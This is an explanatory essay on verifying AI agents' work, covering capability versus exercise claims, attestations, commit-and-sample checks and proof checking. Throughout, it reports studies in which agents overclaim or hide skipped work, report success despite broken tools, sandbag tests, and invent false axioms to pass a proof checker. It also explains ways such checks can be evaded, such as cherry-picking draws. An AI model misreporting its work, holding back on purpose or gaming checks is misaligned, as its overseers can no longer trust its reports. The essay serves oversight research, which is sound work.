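# Verifying what an AI agent did: the difference between capability and faithful exercise

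## The two claims: an agent can do a task, and an agent did it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps. The model calls tools such as a file reader, a web browser or a command line, and chooses each next step based on what the tools return. People now leave agents to work alone for long periods, and often get back only a finished product and a closing message. A verifier, which may be a person or another program, then has to decide what to believe about the work.

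In ordinary speech, people conflate two kinds of claim about agents. A capability claim says that an agent can produce a certain kind of output when asked, under stated conditions. An exercise claim says that a particular agent did particular work on a particular occasion. Most public testing of AI concerns capability. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures what a model can do. Exercise claims are about the past, so they are closer to what an auditor or a court examines. Faithful exercise is a stronger notion, which requires that the agent did the work as claimed and that its output or report accurately reflects that work.

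For example, a user asks an agent to review the 40 files in a software project, and the agent replies that it read all 40 and found two faults. Someone who accepts that reply may be accepting up to five claims: that the agent can review files of this sort, that these 40 files were read, that this agent and no other read them, that the two faults are real, and that the report accurately describes the work.

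The faults are the easiest to check, because they exist whether or not anyone reviewed the files, and anyone who has the files can look for them. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for checking what agents have carried out, makes the same distinction between task obligations that concern a state at completion and those that concern an event in the history of the run.

The claim "It read these 40" is harder to verify, partly because "read" can mean different things. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate ordinary computer applications, records separately that an application served a page and that the page reached the model, and treats neither as evidence that the agent understood or used it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately lenient standard. It counts content as read when a tool call brings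 it into the model's context (the text available to the model), and a file as touched when at least one line that occurs in no other file reaches that context. A file name in a directory listing is not enough. By this standard, an agent can touch all 40 files while most of their lines never reach the model, so the verifier has to decide what "read" means before looking for evidence.

It can also be unclear which agent did the reading. Many agents can start subagents and give them part of the job, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in 61 of the 100 runs that Smyth and colleagues gave it. They credited the main agent with whatever its subagents read. That is fair if the user wants to know whether the review was complete, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know which model saw a confidential file. The term "agent" also needs a definition. Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, defines it as the model together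 with its prompts, orchestration, memory, tools and stopping rules, so the same model in other software is a different agent.

### The logical form of each claim

A capability claim is about possible runs. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give a formal version. They write ξ for a trace, the step-by-step record of a run, and Ξ(g, ζ) for the set of all traces that agent g can generate for task ζ. Then:

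Capable(g, ζ) ⇔ there is a ξ in Ξ(g, ζ) with GoalReached(ξ, ζ) = 1

Under this definition, an agent is capable of a task if at least one trace reaches the goal, by any path. They are mainly interested in permissions, and go on to define "reliable capability", which requires a trace that reaches the goal and in which every action satisfies rules on identity, data access, budget, approval and audit. This definition also only requires that such a trace exists, so an agent may be reliably capable of reviewing the 40 files without ever having opened one.

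People more often state a rate, for example that the agent reaches the goal in at least 90 of 100 runs under conditions c. This is a stronger statement, but it still describes runs in general.

An exercise claim is about a single run, identified by its agent, input and start time. The claim is that this run has some property, for instance that content from each of the 40 files entered the model's context during the run. Faithful exercise also requires that everything the agent reports about the run is true.

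If run r happened and reached the goal, then a trace that reaches the goal exists, so the exercise claim implies the existential capability claim. The existential capability claim does not imply the exercise claim. An exercise claim doesn't imply any particular success rate, and a success rate doesn't imply an exercise claim. To refute an existential capability claim, one has to rule out every possible run, whereas a single unopened file is enough to refute the claim that the agent read all 40.

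A tester who doubts a capability can also repeat the test, but the run r has a fixed history. Gao stresses that losing the evidence does not change what the agent did. Gao therefore separates what happened, what the evidence establishes and what anyone may conclude from it now, and allows a claim to be unresolved as well as true or false. "It read all 40" combines 40 smaller claims, one for each file. If the trace shows that the agent never opened file 12, the whole claim is false, even if the records for file 31 are missing. If the evidence confirms that the agent read 39 files but is missing for the other, the claim is unresolved. In Gao's trial of 30 complete runs in small simulated workplaces, 23 met all their obligations, two broke one and five remained unresolved because a reply that would have settled what the agent owed never arrived. A cruder check that looked only at whether the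 end goal was reached marked those five as failures.

### What "can" means

A capability is a kind of disposition, in the philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility and solubility as standard examples. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. The analogy clarifies the form of the claim that an agent can do a task, but it leaves open what it takes for a model to have a capability. On that question, there is a competing account to the formal definition.

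The rival account starts from the old idea that being able to do something means succeeding if one tries. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) traces this idea back to Hume. Since it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, philosophers of machine learning have replaced trying with a condition on how the model's output is best explained. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling method, its attempts at the task reliably succeed across suitable queries. An output counts as an attempt when that is the best explanation of it.

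Changing the files and the request separately can show whether an agent's report came from reviewing the files. Suppose the user's request mentions trouble in files 12 and 31, and the agent reports faults in those two files. A tester can move the faults to other files and leave the request unchanged. If the report still points to 12 and 31, the agent was copying the user's remark. The tester can then reword the request without changing the files, and a genuine review should find the same faults.

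Under Tripathi and colleagues' existential definition, the copied answer would count towards capability because a trace reached the goal. So would the output of a program that picks words at random, since it might produce a perfect review. The conditional account excludes both. The existential definition suits its purpose of showing that capability alone is too weak a standard for a company to rely on, but the conditional account is more useful to a verifier who wants to know what to expect of an agent. Neither account includes a date.

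Mandelkern distinguishes between general and specific abilities. A person may be able to hit a bullseye in general but unable to hit one at three o'clock today because they are drunk. A claim about a specific ability is closer to a claim about what an agent did, but an agent that was able to review these 40 files at three o'clock on Tuesday may still not have reviewed them.

### Can and did: four combinations

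The case that matters most in practice is an agent that can do a task but skips some of the work, and Smyth and colleagues built their test around it. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, each small enough that all the files fit into every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so lack of room could not explain an unread file. Eleven of the twelve models touched every file in some runs and missed files in others. Some of that variation may come from differences in the size and kind of task, but it is hard to explain by inability alone. In about four out of five incomplete runs, the agent's closing message either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

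An agent can also succeed by luck at a task it has no general ability to do. Mandelkern's example is a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Philosophers dispute whether a lucky hit shows that she was able to make that throw. Mandelkern argues that it does, while others hold that ability requires control, but he expects everyone to agree that it doesn't show a general ability. Similarly, an AI agent with no skill at spotting faults might name two of the 40 files at random. There are 780 possible pairs, so it would name the two faulty files about once in 780 attempts. Even then, it wouldn't have reviewed the project. Under the purely existential definition, an agent can't succeed without having the capability, because the successful run is itself the trace that establishes it. Saying that the agent succeeded without the capability requires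 a rate or the conditional account.

In the last case, the agent could not do the work and did not do it, perhaps because its file reader was broken, but it reports success anyway. In experiments that Smyth and colleagues summarise, Guo and colleagues set up such situations with broken tools, missing files and decoy sources, and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. The agent's closing message may be identical in all four cases.

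### True results and true accounts

Suppose an agent reads 15 of 40 files, happens to find both faults, and reports that it read all 40. Its result is correct, but its account of the work is false. This is an overclaim, which Smyth and colleagues define as a self-report of work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do, regardless of whether the result is correct. An agent may also read all 40 files in full, truthfully say so, and mistake a harmless oddity for a fault. Or it may read 15 files, stop, and say so, which is an honest account of incomplete work.

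The agent's account matters even if the faults are real, because a user who believes that the agent read every file will treat the other 38 as clean. The only evidence that they are clean is the agent's word.

An agent's account can be false even if the agent is careful. Suppose it sends a command and the connection drops. The agent sees the same thing whether or not the command took effect. *ADF-EA* proves that no controller limited to such information can guarantee all three of these things in both cases: that its claims of completion are true, that it never produces the effect twice, and that it eventually finishes the job.

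### A parallel: badges for research code

Computer scientists already make this distinction when they publish. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that runs many of the field's conferences, lets reviewers award badges to papers whose authors submit their code and data. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the "Functional" badge means that the material is documented, consistent, complete and exercisable (the scripts run). A higher badge means that another team has obtained the paper's main results, partly with the authors' own material. sysartifacts' *Badges* gives the current name of this badge as "Results Reproduced". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that it was called "Results Replicated" until ACM swapped the two terms. Even for this badge, the 2020 text requires only that the results agree within a tolerance acceptable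 for the type of experiment.

Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that the badges for working code check whether the code can produce results, not whether it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit sound code and report numbers from a different, more favourable run. To show how little a printed table reveals about its origin, Keita and Homan present two side by side, ask the reader which came from a real experiment, and then disclose that both are made up.

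They want papers to have "experiment nonrepudiation", meaning that each printed result comes with a record that ties it to one particular run, shows any tampering, and can't be changed or later disowned by the author. They distinguish this from reproducibility (whether someone else can rerun the experiment), replicability (whether the rerun gives the same result) and provenance (where the data and code came from).

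Keita and Homan are promoting their own system, and their point works better as a description of badges than as a complaint against them. Most readers of a paper want to know whether the finding holds up, and a successful repeat by another team is evidence that it does. Someone who has ordered a review of 40 files also needs to know whether the agent opened them all. If a second agent finds the same two faults, that confirms the faults but doesn't show whether the first agent opened the other files.

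### Hashes, signatures and challenges

Proposals for settling exercise claims use a few tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. Changing even one character gives a different string, and in practice nobody can find two files that share one. Publishing the hash of a record early is therefore a commitment, because any later change to the record can be detected.

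A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that key and that message. In Keita and Homan's scheme, an independent service hashes the record of a run and signs the hash. This produces an attestation, which is a signed statement about what ran, made by a party other than the one being checked. The service must keep the private key to itself, because an author who held it could sign any record.

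A random challenge is a value or task that nobody could know before the verifier issued it, so a correct answer must have been produced afterward.

Showing that an agent did a task depends on binding, which ties a piece of evidence to one agent, one input and one time. An unaltered record of last week's review has a valid hash, but it isn't evidence of this week's review. When Gao tampered with 48 copies of stored evidence, a check of hashes alone missed 36 binding faults. A usable record also needs a lot of detail, even for a simple task. *Proof of Execution* (2026) uses the example of a request for two weeks of a share's price performance. To reconstruct that run, a verifier needs the contract that authorised it, the sealed trace, and a replay context with the planner's version, the tool definitions and the captured web response.

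### Four views on how to establish what an agent did

Some people hold that checking the result is enough, because if the two faults are real, it does not matter how the agent found them. Others would train agents until their self-reports can be trusted. A third group relies on records outside the agent's reach, so that people can know what happened and, as *Right to History* (2026) puts it, prove it to third parties. The most demanding approach is to verify the computation itself, either with a mathematical proof that it ran as claimed or by running it again and comparing the results.

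## Why a demonstration cannot prove a past act

A demonstration is the easiest evidence to get from an agent. A user who doubts that an agent read all 40 files in a project on Tuesday can give it another project on Friday and watch it work. If it does well, the user learns something about what the agent can do, but almost nothing about whether it read all the files on Tuesday.

### What success and failure prove

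To test a capability, a tester sets a fresh challenge. For the review agent, this could be a project the tester has just written, with faults in places only the tester knows. The agent can't have prepared its answer, so a correct report is evidence that it can find such faults.

One success could be luck, but a run of successes makes luck an unlikely explanation. Suppose the agent succeeds on projects of this kind at some true rate p, and the tester picks 20 such projects independently. The chance that the agent succeeds on all 20 is p²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

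p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

A rate below about 86% would produce 20 successes out of 20 less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore say, with 95% one-sided confidence, that the true rate is above about 86%. A single failure among the 20 lowers this bound to about 78%. The tester needs 59 successes in a row to put the rate above 95%, and 299 to put it above 99%.

These figures apply only if the tester sees every run and the 20 projects resemble the ones the user cares about. If a company runs its agent 200 times and shows only the best 20 runs, those runs are much weaker evidence. Twenty reviews of the same project provide little evidence about how the agent would do on others.

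Failure is harder to interpret. If the agent fails all 20 times, the same arithmetic puts its success rate below about 14%, but only with that prompt, those tools and that time limit. A clearer prompt might raise the rate a great deal. The agent may also be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test can give wrong answers on purpose. Success is harder to fake, because answering a hard, fresh task correctly requires some means of solving it. More trials reduce the role of luck, but they don't correct a bad prompt or expose an agent that holds back every time.

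Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, use fresh challenges as an entrance test for online services that admit only agents. The test-taker receives a technical story and answers a question about it over the web, then does the same with two more stories that refer back to the earlier ones. Each round has a 15-second limit. Xu and colleagues calculate from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds for a story of average length, though they didn't test any people. In their 20 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, the median answer took 7.1 seconds. They also propose that two agents meeting for the first time each write a new challenge for the other.

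Their trial also shows why failure proves less. A session stopped at the first wrong answer, and the 20 sessions produced 47 of a possible 60 rounds. If this count includes every round attempted, at least seven sessions ended before the third round. These early endings don't show that Claude Code isn't an agent. Xu and colleagues list ambiguous questions, misreadings and slow connections among the reasons a genuine agent may fail.

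The prototype drew on 20 sets of stories written in advance, so someone who had seen them all could have prepared for the test. Xu and colleagues also say that passing doesn't establish a lasting identity. A party that forwarded each question to another agent quickly enough would pass too.

### When two histories produce the same evidence

Whether the agent read all 40 files on Tuesday, as it said it had, is a different kind of question. On Friday, the user asks it about file 17, and it answers correctly.

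There are two histories to compare. In one, the agent read file 17 on Tuesday. In the other, it skipped the file on Tuesday and opened it on Friday, after the user asked. Let E stand for everything the user receives. Suppose that every possible E is equally probable in both histories:

P(E | did the work) = P(E | did not do the work)

The user then applies some rule to E, such as a checklist, an expert's judgement or another AI model, to decide whether to believe the agent. The rule uses only E, and E has the same distribution in both histories, so the user is exactly as likely to believe the agent when the claim is false as when it is true. This holds for every rule, so greater expertise or computing power doesn't help.

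Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | did) / P(E | did not)

When the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change. A user who already had good reason to think that this agent rarely skips files can still think so, but the answer about file 17 adds nothing to that reason.

In practice the two probabilities are rarely exactly equal. Suppose the agent would answer correctly 98% of the time if it had read the file on Tuesday, and 97% of the time if it read it only on Friday. A correct answer would then raise a user's confidence from 50% to about 50.3%. A short deadline might distinguish the two histories better if an agent that read the files on Tuesday still has them in its context. If the user asks about all 40 files at once and leaves no time to open them, that agent will do better than one without the files in context.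 But an agent without saved notes usually loses that context when Tuesday's session closes. Even if it did all the work on Tuesday, it then has to open file 17 again on Friday, just as a dishonest agent would have to open it for the first time.

### Identity blindness and precomputation

*Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026) proves a version of this argument for a type of cryptographic puzzle called a verifiable delay function (VDF). A VDF puts an input through a fixed number of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. The VDF then produces an output and a short proof that anyone can check quickly. On an Apple M4 computer, a million steps took about seven seconds and checking the proof took about 12 milliseconds. A valid proof is therefore good evidence that some machine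 did a lot of work in sequence.

It is not evidence of which machine did it. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova call a transcript "capability-only" if a public rule decides whether to accept it and it contains nothing that only one named party could have produced. Their identity-blindness lemma concerns two producers, P₀ and P₁, whose accepted transcripts have the same probability distribution. For any verifier A that receives only an accepted transcript τ:

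Pr[A(τ) = 0 | τ came from P₀] = Pr[A(τ) = 0 | τ came from P₁]

Here an output of 0 means that the verifier names P₀ as the producer. The verifier receives samples from the same distribution in both cases, so its outputs also have the same distribution, and it can't do better than a random guess. The difficulty of the puzzle doesn't matter, because a slow machine eventually finds the same valid proof as a fast one.

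The proof also doesn't show when the work was done. If the puzzle's input is only the hash of a message, whoever chooses the message can solve the puzzle in January and present the solution in June as if they had just finished. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova call this offline precomputation. A server timestamp from June doesn't help, because it records when the solution was published, not when the work started. Their remedy is to mix into the input a random value that a public source releases at a known time, so nobody can start on the puzzle before then.

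The full protocol also records when the answer arrives. If it arrives sooner than a machine with a stated maximum speed could have produced it, a faster machine must have produced it, provided that the random value didn't leak and the recorded times are correct. This still doesn't show that the claimant did the work, because the claimant may have passed the puzzle to someone else.

As long as the agent can still open file 17, no question on Friday, even an unpredictable one, can establish that it had already read the file. The agent could read it after seeing the question and pass off the new work as old. A fresh random value helps against precomputation, where someone passes off old work as new, because it sets the earliest time the work could have begun, but here the user needs the latest time by which the agent had finished reading. A digital signature on the answer doesn't help either,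 because it shows which key signed on Friday, not when the agent read the file.

The user could instead have withdrawn access to the files on Tuesday night. A correct answer on Friday would then be evidence that someone had read or copied file 17 before access ended. A wrong answer would prove little, because an agent that did all the work may have kept no notes.

### A proof that convinces only one person

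In some settings, cryptographers want evidence to be easy to fake. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true, or that the prover has a certain secret, and reveals nothing else. A common illustration uses a ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the back that opens with a password. Alice wants to show Bob that she knows the password. She enters by the left or right passage while Bob waits outside, where he can't see which one she takes. Bob then comes to the entrance and calls out the side from which she must return. If Alice knows the password, she can always do so. Otherwise, she succeeds only when she is already on that side, so her chance of passing 20 rounds is one in 1,048,576.

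Suppose Bob films all 20 rounds and shows the film to Carol. Carol has no reason to be convinced, because Alice and Bob could have agreed on the calls in advance, or filmed many rounds and cut the failures. The film would look the same even if Alice had never known the password. Cryptographers call this kind of fake a simulation and use it to define zero knowledge. If someone without the secret can produce a transcript that looks just like a real one, a real transcript can't reveal the secret, and it can't convince a third party either. Bob is convinced because he knows he chose his calls at random after Alice had gone in, but the film doesn't show that.

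A user who made random checks while the agent was working on Tuesday is in Bob's position, and an insurer or court that later receives a saved copy of the exchange is in Carol's. Some zero-knowledge proofs do convince third parties, because the prover computes each challenge from a hash of its own earlier messages and so can't pick a convenient one. Many proofs that a model carried out a particular computation work this way, but they don't show when the computation happened unless something else ties them to a time.

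### Trained weights and the data behind them

Training an AI model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that it is impossible in general to tell from the weights which data the developer used. The paper is about machine unlearning, in which a model's owner has to remove the influence of someone's data, for example after a privacy request.

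In each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Two different batches can produce almost the same average. An owner who wants to deny having used a particular photo can therefore find each step in the training log that used it, search for other photos that would have produced nearly the same change, and list those instead. The weights stay the same. A verifier who recomputes the steps has to tolerate small differences, because computers don't all round numbers in the same way, so a false log that stays within the tolerance will pass. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a series of saved weights can prove unlearning. An owner can only hope to prove that they ran a suitable algorithm, and that requires outside scrutiny of the process.

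How much this matters in practice depends on how closely the forged steps match the real ones. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the ordinary differences between repeated computations and compared them with the errors that existing forgeries leave. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who tolerates only ordinary differences would catch them. A verifier with the original hardware and software may not need to allow any difference.

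Suliman and colleagues also examined whether two batches can produce exactly the same step. Infinitely many such batches may exist in theory, but it is hard to find one made of valid images and labels, and they suspect that this is infeasible even for simple models. The theoretical result of Thudi and colleagues still holds for any tolerance above zero, but it assumes that the forger has access to the source of the data and can use batches of unlimited size. A training log with a tight tolerance is thus reasonable evidence against known methods of forgery. But the verifier in both papers relies on weights saved at each training step, and neither paper offers a way to work out the training history from the finished model alone.

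Similarly, many different runs of an agent could have ended in the same finished review, with the same two faults and the same closing message.

### What text alone can show

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) make the most general claim of this kind about language models. They argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell whether the model had grounds for its answer or made it up. Their two theorems both depend on assumptions that many agents don't meet.

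One theorem is about a model whose output depends only on the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay, and the study exists in world A but not in world B. Mason and Anand define an honest model as one that gives the correct answer in world A and declines to answer in world B, each with probability at least 1 − ε. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its responses have the same probabilities in both. To be honest, it would have to give the answer with probability at least 1 − ε and decline with at least the same probability. These add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, so no such model can be honest for those values of ε.

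Mason and Anand's other theorem lets the model consult documents and instead limits how much checking the supervisor can do. In either world, some plausible fabrication would take more checking than the limit allows. The supervisor therefore sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training on that reward can't teach the model to answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding a chain of judges doesn't help if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on. Mason and Anand checked their proofs by computer, but for this theorem the check covered only the claim that the training updates are identical. Their argument from there that honest behaviour can't emerge is informal. They also exclude training on examples whose truth people had time to establish beforehand.

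Alongside their theorems, Mason and Anand report an experiment in which they asked models from four open families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, was between 0.28 and 0.36. At 0.5, a supervisor would learn nothing from the stated confidence. These models scored lower because they tended to state more confidence when they were wrong. They were small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind leading agents. Mason and Anand also don't explain how they turned the models' statements into scores.

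The experiment is a poor illustration of the theorems, which apply when true and false answers look the same to the supervisor. Here they looked somewhat different. If false answers tend to come with more confidence, a supervisor can trust confident answers less. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of between 0.64 and 0.72, so the text did carry some information. Mason and Anand also tested an internal signal, the models' uncertainty in predicting each next token. It reached an AUC of 0.757, which is better than any text feature they tried but still leaves many errors.

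Each argument makes an assumption that fails for an agent whose tool calls are visible. What the agent writes can depend on the files it opens as well as on the request, so the proof about the two worlds no longer applies. Mason and Anand say the impossibility still holds with retrieval and tool use if the user sees only text. Their proof doesn't establish that, and they acknowledge soon afterwards that a model with access to documents could in principle behave differently in the two worlds.

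The supervisor of such an agent also sees more than the final text. The sentence "I read all 40 files" looks the same whether or not it is true, but if the agent never opened file 12, the list of its tool calls will have no call for that file. Mason and Anand accept this, and their result does not cover retrieval traces or cryptographically bound provenance. The list of tool calls must come from software that the agent can't edit, since a list the agent wrote itself would just be more text. Some text is also easy to check, such as the agent's claim about the two faults.

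### Ways to separate the two histories

Evidence supports the claim about Tuesday only if it is more probable if the agent did the work than if it didn't. One way to get such evidence is to give the agent a secret that no other agent has, such as a private key. Other producers then can't make the same transcript, so the identity-blindness lemma no longer applies. As long as nobody has copied or borrowed the key, this establishes which agent made a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

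A witness present at the time can supply the missing date. If the server that holds the files logs each request as it arrives, its record for Tuesday will show whether the agent opened file 17 that day, and nothing the agent does on Friday will change that record. The user then has to trust the witness, whose clock might be wrong or who might collude with the agent's operator. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova recommend several witnesses with separate operators, clocks, networks and keys, so that no single party can fabricate the history.

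Someone can also repeat the computation from the saved inputs and compare the results, or check a mathematical proof instead of repeating it. A successful check shows that those inputs lead to that output. It is evidence that the agent did the computation only if the agent had no easier way to get the same output, and it doesn't show when the original computation took place.

When a job consists of many similar pieces, the verifier doesn't have to repeat all of it. The agent first commits to its results for every piece, and the verifier then checks a few at random.

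### Commit first, then check at random

This method comes from work on distributed computing, in which organisations split large calculations among computers that belong to strangers. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001), an early paper on the problem, points out that participants who get paid for their share have a reason to claim credit for work they didn't do. In *Uncheatable grid computing*, Du, Jia and colleagues (2004) posed the problem in a form that closely matches the 40 files. A participant has to compute a function f(x) for every x in a list, and the supervisor wants to be sure that the participant covered the whole list.

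*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) summarises their solution. The supervisor picks a few inputs at random and double-checks the participant's results for those. The participant commits to its results with a Merkle tree, which hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This last hash commits the participant to every result, and the participant can later reveal any one of them with a short proof that it belongs to the tree.

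Murugesan, a co-author of the original scheme, applied it to molecular docking, which simulates how molecules fit together. The supervisor checked only 1,000 of about 100 million energy calculations. The tree also cut the data that the participant had to send from 4.8 gigabytes to 4 megabytes.

For the file review, the agent would write a note on each of the 40 files, including details it could get only from that file. It would then hash the notes and give the user the hash. The user would wait for the hash before choosing ten files at random. The agent would reveal its notes on those ten, and the user would check them against both the hash and the files.

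Suppose the agent skipped four files and made up notes for them. The ten checks miss all four with probability:

C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) = (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The user therefore has about a 70% chance of hitting at least one skipped file. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the general formula for n items, of which k are bad and m get checked:

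P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

For 40 files, it gives these chances of hitting at least one skipped file:

| Files skipped | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Random checks usually expose an agent that skipped most of the job, but they often miss one or two skipped files. To have a 95% chance of finding a single skipped file, the user would have to check 38 of the 40, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

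The calculation works only if the agent commits before anyone knows which files the user will check. An agent that knows the ten files in advance can read just those. If it can still change its notes after the draw, it can read those files then. And if the agent makes the draw itself, it can pick files it has read.

When nobody else sees the draw, the agent may also try more than once. An agent that skipped four files has about a 30% chance of escaping detection in a single draw. If it secretly makes five commitments and shows only the one with the best draw, that chance rises to about 83%. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry to prevent this, mainly for organisations that keep AI test questions private and publish a sample to show the questions' quality. The organisation registers its commitment with several independent servers under a name agreed in advance, and each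 server refuses a second commitment under that name. The protection holds as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and anyone relying on the audit insists on a receipt from each.

NoCherry selects its sample using a randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random value every three seconds. It uses a value published only after the servers have registered the commitment, and anyone can later confirm that this value selects exactly the published sample. This makes the check useful to people in Carol's position. A user who rolls dice at home knows the draw was fair but can't prove it to an insurer. With the beacon, the insurer needs to trust only that any colluding computers in the network were too few to control the value and that at least one required server was honest.

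Even if all ten notes are accurate, the user can rule out with 95% confidence that the agent skipped ten or more files, but not that it skipped nine. Similarly, the stronger schemes in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* let participants prove with high probability only that they did most of their assigned work.

The notes are also weaker evidence than the numbers in a distributed calculation. A supervisor who recomputes f(x) knows what the result should be, but a file review has no single correct output. If the agent's note on file 17 quotes its first and last lines, the agent probably obtained those lines, but it may have ignored the 500 in between. An agent that skims every file could pass all ten checks and still miss a fault.

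The commitment shows that the notes existed when the agent made it, which the question on Friday could not show. But the notes could be much older, and if the files haven't changed, the agent may have reused them from a review last month. A user who controls the files can add a new random line to each file before the run and require the agent to include it in its notes. This would show that something had copied the line since then, although the agent could have found it with a quick search and added it to an old note.

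The notes also don't show who wrote them. The agent could have given the job to another model, and the agent's signature on the commitment would look the same.

Finally, the agent might leave a file off the list. Karamuk and colleagues stress that sampling shows the quality of the items in the commitment, not whether the commitment includes everything it should. If the project has 41 files and the agent commits to notes on 40, even checking every note won't reveal the omission. To detect it, the user needs a list of the files from a source other than the agent.

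## The view that a checked result is enough

For many outputs, nobody needs to know how the agent worked, because anyone can check the output itself. If a user asks an agent to factorise 1,000,009 and it answers 293 × 3,413, the user can multiply the two numbers and see that the product is 1,000,009. The factorisation is correct whether the agent tried every divisor in turn, looked the answer up or guessed, and even if it lied about which of these it did.

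Formal proofs work in a similar way. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends that, where possible, an untrusted program find the result and a small trusted one check it. If the first program makes a mistake, the check may fail, but a false statement still won't pass. In a more everyday example, a passenger asks for a seat on the morning flight. If the airline's database shows the booking, the passenger can fly, whoever made the booking.

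Checking a result often takes much less effort than watching the work. Multiplying two factors is far easier than finding them, while the trace of a long run can contain thousands of steps, and someone has to make sure the trace is genuine. Checking only the result is also appealing because AI produces so much output. Eigner and colleagues note that OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, too many for human referees to read in any reasonable time. About 42% of the main results came with Lean versions, which a computer can check.

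A strong example is CryptoProver, the system described in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026). In it, an agent writes proofs that cryptographic code does what it should, and a program called Verus checks them. The system was applied to Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied a trusted library of mathematical facts and the contracts, which state what each public function must do. The agent wrote everything in between in 11.4 hours, for $467. On a fresh machine, Verus then reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. Of the 196 proof functions in the agent's proof, 108 had no counterpart among the 235 in an earlier proof by human experts. The agent had largely worked out its own proof, and people can rely on the result without retracing how it did so.

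Sun and colleagues also gave the task to the same model without CryptoProver's controls. The model stopped after 7.4 hours and claimed to have finished, but its output had five compiler errors and two verification errors. Checking the output was enough to expose the false claim.

A checked result is enough under three conditions. The specification must cover everything the user wants, the agent must be unable to influence the check, and the way the agent reached the result must not matter in itself.

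### What it takes to check a proof

Meeting these conditions takes a lot of work, even with a proof checker. Sun and colleagues distinguish capability failures, in which the agent can't find a proof within its budget, from trust failures, in which it reports success but its work fails the acceptance checks or breaks the rules of the experiment.

The researchers learned about trust failures from an early version of their system. They had replaced every proof body in the experts' proof of Curve25519-dalek with a placeholder that Verus accepts without proof, which left 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After 24 runs, the agent reported success on 97.1% of what Verus had to verify. A manual audit then found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented, and that another five had caused proofs in other modules to fail. Ten of the 11 axioms were false for some inputs. One amounted to the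 claim that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve.

Verus reported no errors, because a proof from a false axiom can still be valid. Lack of ability doesn't explain the invented axioms, because the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties in a fresh session for $45.

The prompt had told the agent not to add axioms or break other modules. It had also told the agent not to change the specification, and this was the only rule that software enforced. It held in all 451 rounds of work, while the agent broke both of the others. Sun and colleagues therefore introduced eight "gates", which are mechanical checks on each round:

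| Gate | A round fails if |
|---|---|
| Admit count | it filled none of the gaps |
| Axiom drift | it added an axiom |
| Specification drift | it changed what the module has to prove |
| Sibling check | an edited file, or the surrounding part of the library, no longer verifies |
| Tooling drift | it changed the control software, the verifier's settings or the agent's tools |
| Frozen edit | it changed a file that was off limits |
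| Forbidden construct | it added code that makes Verus accept a claim without proof |
| Git recovery | the agent ran a command that reads source code from the version history |

The first seven gates in the table only compare files, so they fit the outcome view well. They turn "a proof that Verus accepts" into a fuller specification of what the user wanted.

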